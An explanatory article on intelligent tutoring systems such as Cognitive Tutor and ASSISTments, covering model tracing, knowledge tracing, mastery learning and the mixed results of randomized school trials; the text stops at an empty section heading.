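# What trials of intelligent tutoring systems show about AI and human competence

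## What is an intelligent tutoring system, and how is learning from one measured?

An intelligent tutoring system, or tutor for short, is a teaching program that checks each step of a learner's work, offers hints and feedback, and chooses the next problem based on an estimate of what the learner already knows. The first ones appeared in the late 1970s, and most of the well-studied ones teach mathematics or programming. Researchers were running controlled trials on them long before students could ask chatbots for homework help. Those trials bear on what people can do on their own after software has helped them at every step, a question that general AI systems have made pressing.

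### One algebra problem

Koedinger's lecture slides, *Learning Science and Technology to Understand Your Domain and Improve Student Learning*, use the equation 3(2x − 5) = 9 to show how the best-known family of tutors works. A student can sensibly begin by multiplying out the bracket to get 6x − 15 = 9, or by dividing both sides by 3 to get 2x − 5 = 3. A common mistake is to multiply only the 2x by 3, which gives 6x − 5 = 9.

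The tutor's software holds a rule for each of these. The first is roughly: if the goal is to solve a(bx + c) = d, then rewrite it as abx + ac = d. When the student types a line, the software applies its rules to the current state of the problem to generate every next line they allow, then checks whether the student's line is among them. This is called model tracing, and *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Aleven, 2010) describes the algorithm in detail. If the line matches a correct rule, the tutor accepts it. If it matches the rule for the common error, the tutor shows a message written for that error (Koedinger's template is "You need to multiply c by a also"). The tutor marks any other line as wrong without explaining why.

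The tutor also uses the matching rule to diagnose what a student can do. A student who writes 6x − 15 = 9 has presumably used the distributing rule, so the tutor has evidence about that specific skill, which a mark for the whole problem would not give.

All this depends on the rules covering what students actually do. Aleven's demonstration tutor for adding 1/6 and 3/8 has to accept 24, 48 or even 624 as the common denominator, let the student fill in the converted fractions in any order, and still catch a student who adds the denominators. Writing such rules is slow. Aleven cites an estimate of 200 to 300 hours of skilled labor for each hour of instruction, while *Cognitive Tutor Algebra I* (Corbett, 2002) puts the figure at just over 100 for a set of middle-school courses. The tutor marks a correct step wrong if the rules do not cover it, though this seems to have been rare. *Cognitive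 Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) describes versions of a programming tutor that ran any unrecognized solution on test cases, and about 5% of those solutions worked.

A student who is stuck can ask for one hint after another. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes three levels of hints. The first gives the goal of the step, the second explains in general terms how to reach it, and the third tells the student exactly what to do. For the equation above, the second hint might tell the student to distribute the 3 across the parentheses, and the third, called the bottom-out hint, would give 6x − 15 = 9.

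Designers have disagreed about that last hint. University students worked unsupervised, so in their version it had to give an action that would work. In high schools, Corbett and colleagues report, the last hint often stopped short of the answer so that students would call the teacher over instead of copying. But *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (Sales and Pane, 2020) describes a later version of the algebra software in which the last hint shows the complete solution. *Intelligent Tutors for Adult Learners* (2024) describes a recent system that still uses the three levels of hints and also gives the solution in the last one.

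Giving the answer can help because it turns the step into a worked example, which students can learn from. Koedinger and Aleven (2021), in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*, add that the tutor will test the same skill again later, when the student has to show it without help. But students can also click straight through to the answer, type it in and move on, a habit that researchers call gaming the system.

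### From a theory of skill to a school course

The design came from psychology. In 1982 John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University completed a version of ACT, his theory of how people acquire skills. The theory separates knowing a fact from being able to use it. A student can learn from one sentence that dividing both sides of an equation by the same number keeps them equal, but still not know when to do it. According to Anderson, the ability to use a fact consists of many small if-then rules, and a person learns each rule only by using it on problems.

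If that is right, a program that contains the rules and has students practice them with prompt correction should teach well. Anderson and colleagues say they mainly wanted to learn about skill acquisition, and that classroom results were a secondary concern. In 1983 they began building tutors for the programming language LISP and for geometry proofs. In a short course the following year, students using the LISP tutor finished the exercises 30% faster than students in an ordinary programming environment and scored 43% better on the test afterwards. An algebra tutor that the group tried in classrooms in 1987–88 made no difference.

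A later algebra program did better. *Intelligent Tutoring Goes to School in the Big City* (Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) describes it under the name PAT, when more than 500 students in three Pittsburgh high schools were using it. It became Cognitive Tutor, which Carnegie Learning sold with a textbook and teacher training. By 2010, about 500,000 American students a year were using Cognitive Tutors, according to Aleven. They typically spent two of every five class periods at the computer and the rest in lessons and group work with the teacher. Most of the trials tested this whole course rather than the software alone.

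### Estimating what a student knows

Model tracing deals with one step at a time. To choose the next problem, the tutor needs a running estimate for each skill, and the classic method is knowledge tracing. Corbett and colleagues set out its assumptions, which are deliberately crude. At any moment a student either has learned a rule or has not. Every chance to use the rule is also a chance to learn it. The evidence is noisy, since students guess and students slip. Four numbers describe each skill:

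- P(L₀), initial knowledge: the probability that the student knows the rule before the first problem.
- P(T), learning: the probability of picking the rule up at any one opportunity.
- P(G), guess: the probability of a correct answer from a student who does not know the rule.
- P(S), slip: the probability of an error from a student who does.

The developers fit these numbers in advance to the records of earlier students. Write L for the current estimate that the student knows the rule, and T, G and S for the other three. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

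L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

and after an error

L′ = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)].

Either way, the tutor then allows for the possibility that the student has just learned the rule:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T.

Suppose the probability of initial knowledge is 0.3, of learning 0.1, of a guess 0.2 and of a slip 0.1, and the student gets the first step right. She may have known the rule and not slipped (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27), or not known it and guessed (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). The probability that she knew it is therefore 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. Adding a tenth of the remaining 0.34, for the chance that she learned the rule on this step, brings the estimate to 0.69. Two more correct answers raise it above the usual threshold of 0.95, at which the tutor treats the skill as learned.

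| First attempt on the step | Estimate before | After the evidence | After the chance to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, correct | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Second problem, correct | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Third problem, correct | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Three right answers are enough for 98% confidence because the guess rate is low. A student who did not know the rule would guess all three correctly less than 1% of the time. A wrong answer on the third problem would have lowered the estimate from 0.92 to about 0.63, and the student would then have needed two more correct answers to pass the threshold.

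The same formulas apply to hints. Usually only the student's first action on a step counts, and asking for a hint first is treated as an error. With the numbers above, a hint request on the first problem lowers the estimate from 0.30 to about 0.15, and entering the answer afterwards doesn't raise it. If a student began every step by asking for a hint, her estimate would level off around 0.11 however many problems she finished. This convention underestimates students who ask out of caution but could have managed alone. However, it prevents answers supplied by the tutor from being counted as the student's knowledge, a check that an assistant that simply supplies solutions lacks.

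The 0.95 cutoff is meaningful only within this particular model. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) compared the classic model with newer neural-network models and found that the same cutoff produced very different decisions about who could move on. This is partly because the classic model estimates whether the student has the skill, while the neural models estimate whether the next answer will be correct. In the example above, even a student who certainly has the skill slips one time in ten, so the chance of a correct next answer never rises above 0.90. If a tutor required 0.95 on that scale, she could never move on. The original model also assumes that students never forget a rule once they learn it. Later variants relax this assumption, but a mastery check mark from the classic version applies only to the day the student earned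 it.

### Mastery learning, as designed and as used

In mastery learning, a student moves on only when the software rates the current skills as learned. Within a section of the course, the tutor keeps assigning problems that exercise the student's weak skills until every skill in the section has passed the threshold. Fast students finish early and slow ones get more practice, whereas an ordinary class gives all students the same amount of time and their achievement varies.

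Corbett's 2002 paper reports a small experiment on this with the programming tutor. Ten students worked through a fixed set of 30 problems. Twelve others, the mastery group, did the same 30 and then extra problems assigned based on the estimates. They did about 40% more problems but spent only 15% more time. On a test afterwards, the mastery group averaged 85% and the fixed group 68%. The sample was small, and the mastery group had more practice as well as better-targeted practice, so the experiment can't show how much the targeting contributed.

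The high-school students whom Corbett and colleagues describe had only 25 to 45 hours a year on the computer and a curriculum to get through, so the developers capped the number of problems per section. A student who mastered every skill "graduated" from the section, and one who reached the cap was "promoted" regardless. At their main Pittsburgh site, an average of 18% of students graduated from each section. The rest moved on without having mastered it, by the tutor's estimate. In *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Sales and Pane (2017) analyzed records from a trial that began in 2007, where 82% of some 87,000 worked sections ended in mastery. The schools and software versions differed, so the two figures do not establish a trend, but they show that students who use a mastery-learning tutor can have very different experiences.

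### Doing well with help and doing well without it

Assisted performance is how well someone does with the help switched on, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does without it. *Learning Versus Performance*, a 2015 review by the psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork, makes a closely related distinction between performance, which can be measured during practice or right after it, and learning, the relatively lasting change that supports remembering and using the material later. The review collects evidence that performance can improve without lasting learning, and that people can learn without performing better during practice. Spreading practice out over time, for instance, often lowers performance during practice but improves it on a later test.

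Anderson and colleagues found that explaining errors to students using the LISP tutor improved their performance on the exercises without a measurable gain in learning. Some students got messages explaining their errors, while others were told only that they had made one. Students who got explanations made fewer errors per rule (15% against 22%) and fixed more of their errors on the first try (65% against 38%). But on a quiz straight after the exercises, the two groups scored 90% and 91%, and on the final exam, students with explanations scored 76% and those without scored 80%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The explanations were still of some use, because they helped students finish the exercises faster.

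Scores earned inside a tutor also don't separate the student's ability from the software's help. Koedinger and Aleven point out that the design guarantees a correct response at every step, because a student who cannot produce it can get it from the bottom-out hint. A persistent student who can't solve the problems can therefore finish them, just as a competent student can. Measuring what the student can do alone requires a test without the tutor.

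Knowledge tracing tries to estimate, from a student's work inside the tutor, what the student can do without it, and it comes fairly close. In a study of 25 programming students, the model predicted average scores of 94%, 89% and 86% on three tests taken without the tutor's help, and the students averaged 88%, 81% and 81%. Corbett and colleagues report two follow-up studies that looked for the reason the model overestimated. Lower motivation on the test did not fit, since the students who fell short had worked longer at it than the others, and neither did forgetting. They settled on the explanation that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor, such as picking whichever programming operator did not yet have a check mark on the on-screen skill meter, which the test did not have. The weaker a student's factual knowledge of the subject, the more the model overestimated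 the score (a correlation of −0.63).

So the test has to be unassisted, and its form matters too. Anderson and colleagues blamed the failure of their 1987–88 algebra tutor mainly on its interface, which laid out solutions in boxes that students could not map onto the line-by-line algebra of a paper test. Their programming tutors supplied punctuation and brackets automatically, so graduates who could choose the right commands had some trouble writing syntax they had never practiced, though this was not a serious hurdle. A quiz on the last day of practice, in the same interface with the hints turned off, is a weaker test of competence than a paper exam some months later, even though both are unassisted.

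### What a trial compares

Researchers compare students who had the tutor with students who did not, because a before-and-after test cannot separate the tutor's effect from everything else that happened that year. Assigning the tutor at random makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured.

Trials can randomize students, classes or schools. Randomizing students gives the most precise answer for a given number of people, and it suits laboratory questions such as whether error messages help. It works badly for a whole course, because one class can hardly follow two textbooks and students at neighboring computers help each other. When classes are randomized, differences between teachers can affect the results. In an early study of a newer geometry tutor, summarized by Anderson and colleagues, students who had both the tutor and a teacher from the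 project averaged just over five correct proofs out of eight. Students with only one of the two, or neither, averaged just over three. If enthusiastic teachers had used the tutor and other teachers had taught the control classes, the software would have appeared responsible for a gain it did not produce alone.

Randomizing schools most closely matches the decision a school district faces. The RAND Corporation's large trial of Cognitive Tutor did this, matching schools into pairs or triples before randomly assigning them. But randomizing schools makes the results less precise. Students in one school share teachers and a neighborhood, so their scores are not independent, and a trial with thousands of students in a few dozen schools has much of the uncertainty of a sample of a few dozen students.

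In a randomized trial, some students assigned to the program barely log in, and some control students get access to it. Intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to the program with everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not they used the program. In the RAND data, 95 students from control schools appeared in the tutor's logs, presumably because they had changed schools, and Sales and Pane kept them in the control group.

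Although those 95 did use the tutor, grouping students by what they did would bias the comparison, because it would also group them by what kind of students they are. In Sales and Pane's study of hints, for example, students who knew more algebra asked for fewer hints, so a plain comparison would make hints look harmful even if they did nothing. Intention-to-treat analysis keeps the comparison fair by leaving students in their randomly assigned groups, but it answers a narrower question. It estimates the effect of being assigned the program under real conditions, including half-hearted use. A disappointing result may mean that the tutor does not teach or that few students used it as intended, and the overall estimate does not distinguish between the two.

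### Effect sizes and the choice of test

Trials use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common measure called the effect size. This is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the treatment group averages 53, the control group 50, and the SD is 15, the effect size is 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 58th.

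An effect size in standard deviations (SD) depends on how much students' scores vary as well as how much the teaching raises them. Three extra points equal 0.2 SD when the SD is 15 and 0.4 SD when it is 7.5, so the same teaching can look twice as effective in a selective college, where students are more alike, as in a mixed high school. Anderson and colleagues called such numbers "virtually meaningless except to establish the direction of the difference". They preferred to compare how long students took to reach a fixed level of achievement, and in their best result students reached the same level in a third of the time. Their criticism is a good reason not to rank programs by effect sizes from different tests and different students, but it goes too far when two groups from one population take the same broad test, because the SD is the same for both and the effect size is easy to interpret.

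Who wrote the test matters at least as much. In the first assessment of the algebra course, in 1993–94, Corbett and colleagues report that Cognitive Tutor students scored twice as high as comparison students on tests of problem solving and of moving between tables, graphs and equations. On standardized tests of traditional algebra they scored 10% higher. These were the same course and the same year, and nobody had assigned the students at random. (The figures are percentages of the comparison group's score, so they do not convert to SDs without knowing the spread.)

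The tests of problem solving covered material that the new course emphasized and the comparison classes largely did not, so part of the doubling reflects a difference in what the two groups had studied. A developer's test can detect learning that a general exam misses, which makes it useful for checking whether students learned what the program was meant to teach. But it doesn't fairly measure whether the program beats an ordinary course, because the ordinary course had different goals. A standardized test is fairer for that comparison but less sensitive, since many of its questions cover nothing that the tutor taught. The same year of teaching can therefore produce a large effect on a developer's test and a small one on a standardized test, and both results can be accurate.

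## What did the randomized trials of Cognitive Tutor find?

Researchers have run at least five randomized trials of Cognitive Tutor courses in American schools since 2000, four in algebra and one in geometry. Their estimates range from about 0.4 SD in favor of the tutor to more than 0.2 SD against it. The largest trial, which the RAND Corporation ran in 147 schools, found no benefit in its first year but a gain of about 0.2 SD for high-school students in its second.

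The fullest account of all five is *Cognitive Tutor* (2016), a review by the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's service for judging education research. It gives each result as the number of percentile points an average comparison student would move if given the tutor course, so an effect of 0.2 SD appears as about 8 points.

### Three small algebra trials

Steve Ritter, a founder of Carnegie Learning, and his colleagues ran the first trial in the 2000–01 school year, in three junior high schools near Oklahoma City. Six teachers each taught some ninth-grade classes with Cognitive Tutor and others with a textbook course, with classes assigned at random. A gifted teacher would therefore have raised scores in both groups. The teachers had used the textbook course for years and were new to the tutor, so their experience, if anything, favored the textbook.

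To save money, the researchers tested only one textbook class per teacher. Just over a quarter of the students in the tested classes dropped out of the analysis, which left 153 tutor students and 102 textbook students. On an end-of-course algebra exam from the Educational Testing Service, the tutor group scored 15 percentile points higher. Carnegie Learning's *2023 ESSA Math Research Report* (2023) gives an effect size of 0.38 SD with a p-value of .091. If the course made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only when that figure is below 5%.

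The second trial, by Cabalo and colleagues, took place in Maui County, Hawaii, in 2005–06. Nine teachers volunteered, and again each taught both kinds of class. The 344 students were mostly in high school, with some eighth graders and a few community-college students. On a standard algebra test, the tutor group ended 7 percentile points behind, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tutor classes spent the fall on the course's group activities and started using the software only in January, so the trial tested at most a few months of tutoring.

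The third result comes from a national study of educational software that Congress had ordered. Campuzano and colleagues reported its second year in 2009. Eighteen algebra teachers in nine high-poverty schools took part, and within each school chance decided who would use Cognitive Tutor. Students spent an average of about 31 hours on the software over 18 weeks. According to the What Works Clearinghouse, the 142 tutor students finished 9 percentile points behind the 128 others on the same exam that Ritter had used, again without statistical significance. (The review's own summary table gives the range of algebra results as −7 to +19, which leaves out this −9. Its average of +4 fits the −9, so the slip is probably in the range.)

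None of these trials was big enough to detect an effect of 0.2 SD reliably. With 270 students, the margin of error would be roughly plus or minus 0.24 SD, and wider once we account for students sharing a teacher. Adjusting for earlier test scores helps, but not enough to settle much with eighteen teachers. The Oklahoma result looks promising and the other two look discouraging, but none of them gave a district enough evidence to choose a textbook.

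### The geometry trial

Pane and colleagues ran the geometry trial in eight high schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, between 2005 and 2008. Each school held one tutor class and one ordinary geometry class in the morning, and one of each in the afternoon. The researchers randomly assigned students to the two courses. They also randomly assigned the two teachers to courses in the morning and had them swap in the afternoon, so that each teacher taught both.

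Students who used the tutor scored lower than the comparison students on the district's geometry exam. What Works Clearinghouse's *An Experiment to Evaluate the Efficacy of Cognitive Tutor Geometry* (2016) reports average scores of 17.01 and 18.79, respectively. The difference is statistically significant and amounts to 8 percentile points, or about 0.2 SD. Many students had left the study by the end, but the two groups among the 669 who remained had been similar enough at the start for the reviewers to accept the comparison.

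The choice of exam may explain part of the loss. The district's standard course presumably prepared students for the district's own exam, while the tutor course emphasized inductive problem solving. But the district had written a pacing guide to ensure that the tutor classes covered the required content. Inadequate training is not an obvious cause, since each teacher had three days of it beforehand and another during the year, much as in the algebra trials. The result applies to one geometry course in one district, but it shows that students can learn less of what their schools test from a course built around a tutor than from the course it replaces.

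### The RAND trial

In 2007 the Department of Education gave RAND about $6 million to test the algebra course on a much larger scale. Schools got only the support any customer would get, which included four days of teacher training. John Pane, who led the trial, told Education Week that schools left to themselves don't always run a program as intended, so results from those conditions are more likely to hold elsewhere (Morones, 2013).

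The trial covered 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in Alabama, Connecticut, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas. Within each matched pair or triple of schools, researchers randomly assigned schools to adopt the tutor course or keep their existing algebra course, which usually came from one of three big textbook publishers. Each school took part for two years, with a new group of students each year. In total, the trial included about 18,700 high-school and 6,800 middle-school students. The final test was a 32-question multiple-choice algebra exam written by a commercial test publisher, not by Carnegie Learning or the researchers.

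Sales and Pane give the estimates for each year and school level with 95% margins of error. The table lists these estimates alongside results from the four earlier trials, converted from percentiles to standard deviations (SDs).

| Trial | Unit assigned at random | Students | Effect (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, algebra | Classes | 255 | +0.38 | No |
| Maui, algebra | Classes | 344 | −0.18 | No |
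| Federal software study, algebra | Teachers | 270 | −0.23 | No |
| Baltimore County, geometry | Students and teachers | 669 | −0.20 | Yes |
| RAND, high schools, year 1 | Schools | 5,328 | −0.10 ± 0.2 | No |
| RAND, high schools, year 2 | Schools | 5,738 | +0.22 ± 0.2 | Yes, before correction |
| RAND, middle schools, year 1 | Schools | about 6,800 over both years | −0.03 ± 0.2 | No |
| RAND, middle schools, year 2 | Schools | (included above) | +0.19 ± 0.3 | No |

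The second-year high-school gain, the result that people quote, has a margin of error that runs from just above zero to about 0.4 SD. "Before correction" means before adjusting for the number of comparisons. Testing two groups of students gives a researcher two chances to find a significant result by luck, and when the What Works Clearinghouse applied a stricter threshold to allow for this, the second-year gain was no longer significant. That correction is perhaps a little harsh here, because the researchers expected teachers to run the course better once they had experience with it. They analyzed the years separately for that reason, and were looking for a gain only in the second year.

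The middle-school estimate for the second year is nearly as large but much less certain. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, the funder's summary, suggests that the estimate may not have been statistically significant because the sample was smaller. Sales and Pane also note that the tutor and control groups in middle school had different pretest scores. Algebra is optional for many middle-school students, so adopting the tutor may have changed which students signed up. If it did, the two groups were no longer alike, and the comparison is less reliable despite the randomization.

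Ritter, of Carnegie Learning, told Morones that the result was equivalent to doubling what a student learns in a year of high-school mathematics. That can be true only if students ordinarily gain about 0.2 SD on such a test in a year, so "doubling" makes a modest difference sound very large. The claim also leaves out the first year. Over both years together, the high-school students gained an average of 3 percentile points, which was not statistically significant. A school that adopted the course could reasonably have expected no gain in the first year and a modest gain after that.

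### A course, a textbook and a computer program

All five trials compared one course with another. In the RAND trial, the schools that adopted Cognitive Tutor got new textbooks, new software and training in a different way of teaching. In lessons away from the computer, teachers were to have students work in groups and explain their reasoning. Any of these changes could have caused any rise in scores.

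Teachers using the course reported more group work and other progressive practices, according to the trade news site K-12 Dive. RAND said at the time that it could not tell whether the software or the overall structure of the program had caused the gain. The trial had no group of schools that received the textbook and training without the software, so the 0.2 SD is the effect of the whole package. The software could have contributed all of that gain or very little, or even reduced it if the classroom lessons helped enough to compensate.

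The software may not have caused the bad results either. Students in the geometry course may have done worse because of its lessons, and the Maui classes fell behind after an autumn without any software.

### Why did scores rise only in the second year?

*Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) examined the software's records from 18 of the high schools that had good data for both years, with 4,460 students in all. In the second year, students spent less time on the tutor, followed its sequence less closely and mastered fewer sections. This suggests that the second-year results can't be explained by schools learning to use the tutor properly.

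| Typical student, or share of sections | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours on the software | 33.5 | 23.8 |
| Median problems worked | 309 | 228 |
| Median sections worked | 43 | 36.5 |
| Median units worked (groups of sections) | 9 | 10 |
| Sections ending in mastery | 85% | 81% |
| Sections the teacher cut short | about 1% | about 2% |

In the first year, most students went through the units in the standard order, and those who worked more got further. In the second year, many schools in Texas, Kentucky and Michigan asked for customized versions to fit their state standards or test dates, and students skipped around. More students worked on linear equations with variables on both sides than on any of the six units before it. Teachers also moved students on manually more often, usually in the second half of the year.

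Much of this happened in Texas, which the averages don't show. The share of sections there that ended in mastery fell from 84% to 59%, and teachers cut short about 14% of sections, up from 3%. In the other states combined, the mastery rate fell only from 85% to 83%. Usage rose in Michigan, Louisiana and Connecticut. Most schools therefore did not abandon mastery learning in the second year, but they didn't practice it more faithfully either, so better adherence to the software's design cannot explain the improvement.

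The customizing itself may have helped. Teachers may have sent students to the topics that mattered most for their course, and so got more out of fewer hours. Sales, Prihar and colleagues found in *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems* that the tutor's effect varied from one exam question to another, which would make the choice of topics important. But another finding from the logs is evidence against this explanation. Students whom the teacher had moved out of an unfinished section at least once scored 0.15 SD lower on the final exam than similar students in the same class.

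That comparison is observational, and teachers may have moved students who were already struggling in ways that the pretest missed. When Israni and colleagues allowed for a hidden difference as important as the pretest, the margin of error grew to 0.14 SD, so the interval nearly included zero. The relationship also varied widely between classrooms and was positive in some. Because the comparison is between classmates, it provides little evidence about customized sequences, which a school usually adopted for everyone. It could be harmful to pull one student out of an unfinished section but useful to reorder the course for a whole school.

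Teachers may instead have improved at teaching the part of the course away from the computer. The software didn't record how well they led group work or used the textbook, so the logs don't show whether this happened. The federal software study offers weak evidence against it, from only 18 teachers. They were also in their second year with the course, and their students still did no better than the comparison group.

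Chance is the remaining possible explanation. The two high-school estimates differ by 0.32 SD. If they were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 0.28, so the change from one year to the next only just exceeds it. The change for middle schools is within the margin of error.

### Did students who mastered more gain more?

If the tutor works through mastery learning, the students who mastered most of their sections should have gained the most from it. This is hard to check because control students have no mastery record, and comparing the strongest tutor students with the whole control group would overstate the tutor's effect, since those students started ahead.

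A student who mastered most of her sections in the tutor should be compared with control students who would have mastered as many if their schools had received it. Because schools were assigned at random, the control schools should have about the same proportion of such students, but nobody can identify them individually. Principal stratification is a statistical method for making the comparison without identifying them. It groups students by what they would do if they had the tutor, a trait that doesn't depend on whether they get it, and estimates the tutor's effect within each group.

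Sales and Pane applied it to 5,308 high-school students from the second year. They first needed a fair measure of mastery, because a student who finished four easy sections and one who finished forty hard ones could have the same percentage. They used a model that separates the student from the material:

probability that a student masters a section = 1 / (1 + e^−(η − δ))

Here η is the student's tendency to master sections and δ is the section's difficulty. A student whose η equals the section's δ has a 50% chance of mastering it, and a student whose η is one unit higher has a 73% chance.

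Among tutor students, the model then relates η to facts known before the course began, such as pretest score, race, sex and special-education status. Together with the student's state, these explain about 39% of the variation in η. The same relationship gives a range of plausible η values for each control student. The model draws from these ranges many times and each time compares the exam scores of tutor and control students with similar η, so the final estimate reflects the uncertainty about control students' η.

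The effect of the course appeared to be smaller for students with a greater tendency to master sections (η). The estimated effect was 0.083 SD smaller for a student at the 75th percentile of η than for one at the 25th, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.212 to +0.045. That interval includes zero, so the data do not establish that students who mastered less gained more. Given its upper end, if the model is right, students who mastered more are unlikely to have had the large advantage that the theory of mastery learning would predict.

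Sales and Pane tested whether the method produces false patterns by running it on made-up data in which copies of the tutor students served as the control group. The true effect was therefore zero for every student, and the model showed no trend. Randomization makes the estimated effect fair for students at a given level of η, but students at different levels still differ in other ways. Those who mastered fewer sections had lower pretest scores, and the course may have done more for weaker students, perhaps through its classroom lessons. The results therefore don't show that failing to master a section is harmless, or that the software should promote students sooner.

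*Exploring Causal Mechanisms in a Randomized Effectiveness Trial of the Cognitive Tutor* (Sales and Pane, 2015), an earlier and cruder analysis, split students at the median of each measure. Students who would encounter more sections than the median student gained 0.30 SD, while the rest gained nothing measurable (−0.02 SD). Students who would spend more time on the software also seemed to gain more (0.32 SD against 0.12), but the interval around the 0.32 estimate ran from −0.21 to 0.85. Students who needed more hints and made more errors gained less.

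So the course did more for students who worked through a lot of material but, as far as anyone can tell, no more for students who reliably mastered it. The number of sections a student meets also depends on how quickly she works and how much computer time her teacher allows, so this pattern does not establish that coverage matters more than mastery. Coverage also cannot easily explain the difference between the two years, since the typical student worked fewer sections in the year when scores rose.

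### How federal reviewers judged the evidence

In July 2009 the What Works Clearinghouse rated the algebra course "potentially positive" for middle-school mathematics, based only on the Oklahoma trial. By June 2016 it had evidence from more trials and rated the algebra course "mixed" and the geometry course "potentially negative".

The "mixed" rating was based on five studies. The What Works Clearinghouse counted two as positive: the Oklahoma trial, whose effect was large enough to count although it was not statistically significant, and the 1993–94 Pittsburgh comparison, which did not assign students at random. People from Carnegie Learning took part in both. The Clearinghouse rated the three trials by outside organizations, in Maui, in the federal software study and at RAND, as indeterminate. This pattern need not mean bias, because the people who built a course may run it better than anyone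 else. But a school that buys the course will usually get conditions closer to those of the outside trials.

Reviewers have disagreed even about whether particular trials were sound. The June 2016 report accepted the Oklahoma trial without reservations, but that September a separate review by What Works Clearinghouse (2016) rejected it because nobody had shown that the two groups in the analysis started out alike. The June reviewers had reservations about the high-school part of the RAND trial, since students enrolled after the schools knew which course they would teach, but in September What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale [High school]* (2016) accepted it without reservations.

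The disagreement has continued. What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026) lists a December 2025 review that rated the RAND study below standard and two May 2026 reviews that accepted it without reservations. The grades depend on each review's rules and on which students it covers, so vendors and critics can each cite a grade that supports their view. The reviews agree more about the results, and none of those that list results marks the second-year gain as statistically significant.

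### MATHia

There appears to be no completed randomized trial of MATHia, Carnegie Learning's current tutoring software and the successor to Cognitive Tutor. In an early evaluation, the West Virginia Department of Education (2018) followed middle schools in two districts that replaced their whole mathematics curriculum with MATHia and its accompanying lessons in 2011–12. Very few students used the software as much as the company recommended, and the evaluators warned against treating the results as a fair test of it.

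Carnegie Learning still advertises "2x Growth" from the RAND trial on its research page, next to a 2021 study of MATHia that was not randomized. According to a company press release, students in the 2021 study who completed more MATHia lessons in middle school did better in algebra later. Diligent and able students complete more lessons of any kind, so the finding would be unsurprising even if MATHia taught them nothing.

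Newer trials of the company's other products are under way. *Personalizing Math Instruction At Scale*, from the research network J-PAL, describes a randomized trial of an online program for struggling middle-school students. Carnegie Learning also announced a trial of its tutoring service with the University of Michigan for the 2025–26 school year. That trial is to include at least 350 students in two schools, about as many students as the Maui trial, so its result will probably be just as uncertain unless the effect is large.

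## Did other tutors do better, and did the gains last?

Some other tutors did better. ASSISTments, a free homework program, raised seventh graders' mathematics scores by 0.18 SD in a trial in Maine. Mindspark, an Indian program, produced about twice that gain in less than five months. Recruits taught by the US Navy's Digital Tutor were better at fixing computer networks than technicians with years of experience. But researchers tested nearly all of these learners as soon as the teaching ended. The main exception is a second ASSISTments trial, in North Carolina, which found a gain of 0.10 SD a year later.

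### Homework with instant feedback

With ASSISTments, the teacher chooses the problems, usually from the class's textbook. Students work on paper and type in their answers, and the program immediately marks each one right or wrong. Students can try again or ask for a hint, but they can't move on until they enter the right answer. The teacher then gets a report showing which problems the class found hard and which wrong answers were common, so she can spend the homework review on those.

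This is a simpler program than Cognitive Tutor. It mostly checks answers, while Cognitive Tutor checks each line of work, and it lets the teacher choose the problems. But it does offer basic mastery learning, through problem sets that a student finishes by getting, for example, three similar problems right in a row.

*Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement* (Roschelle, Feng and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial of ASSISTments with 2,850 seventh graders in 43 Maine schools. Teachers had a year to get used to the program before the researchers measured its effect on the next year's students. Control schools kept their usual homework practices. Students used ASSISTments for an average of only 14 hours over the year, but they scored 0.18 SD higher than control students on a commercial standardized test, with a margin of error of about 0.12. The RAND trial found a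 gain of about the same size for high schools in its second year, but the Maine estimate is more precise, and the Maine schools didn't have to change their textbooks or the pace of their courses.

Because both groups did homework from their own textbooks, the trial comes closer than RAND's to isolating what the software adds. But it tested feedback for students together with reports for teachers, who also got several days of training and visits from a coach. Roschelle and colleagues describe some evidence that the feedback helps by itself. In an earlier two-day experiment, 63 students all typed their homework into a computer, and those who got feedback immediately scored higher afterwards than those who got it from a teacher the next day.

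Sales and colleagues checked whether the Maine gain was largest on the exam questions closest to what students had practiced, as one might expect if practice with feedback caused it. They didn't find this pattern. That could mean that much of the gain came from teachers' use of the reports, but the check was rough because it relied on one staff member's judgment of which topic each exam question covered.

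*Scaling Teachers' Professional Development for ASSISTments Companion Report* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a later study with much lighter support for teachers, who attended eight online sessions instead of summer workshops and visits from a coach. The study followed 59 teachers and 2,855 students in 24 states between 2022 and 2024. The researchers compared each student with the average of up to 51 similar students from a national testing database, rather than assigning schools at random, and found no significant difference overall. Students who had started below the 50th percentile gained 0.10 SD. In Maine, too, weaker students had gained more (0.29 SD in the bottom half, against 0.12 in the top half). The lighter training may explain the smaller overall effect, but by 2022 many of the comparison students were probably using similar software.

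### What the tutor replaced

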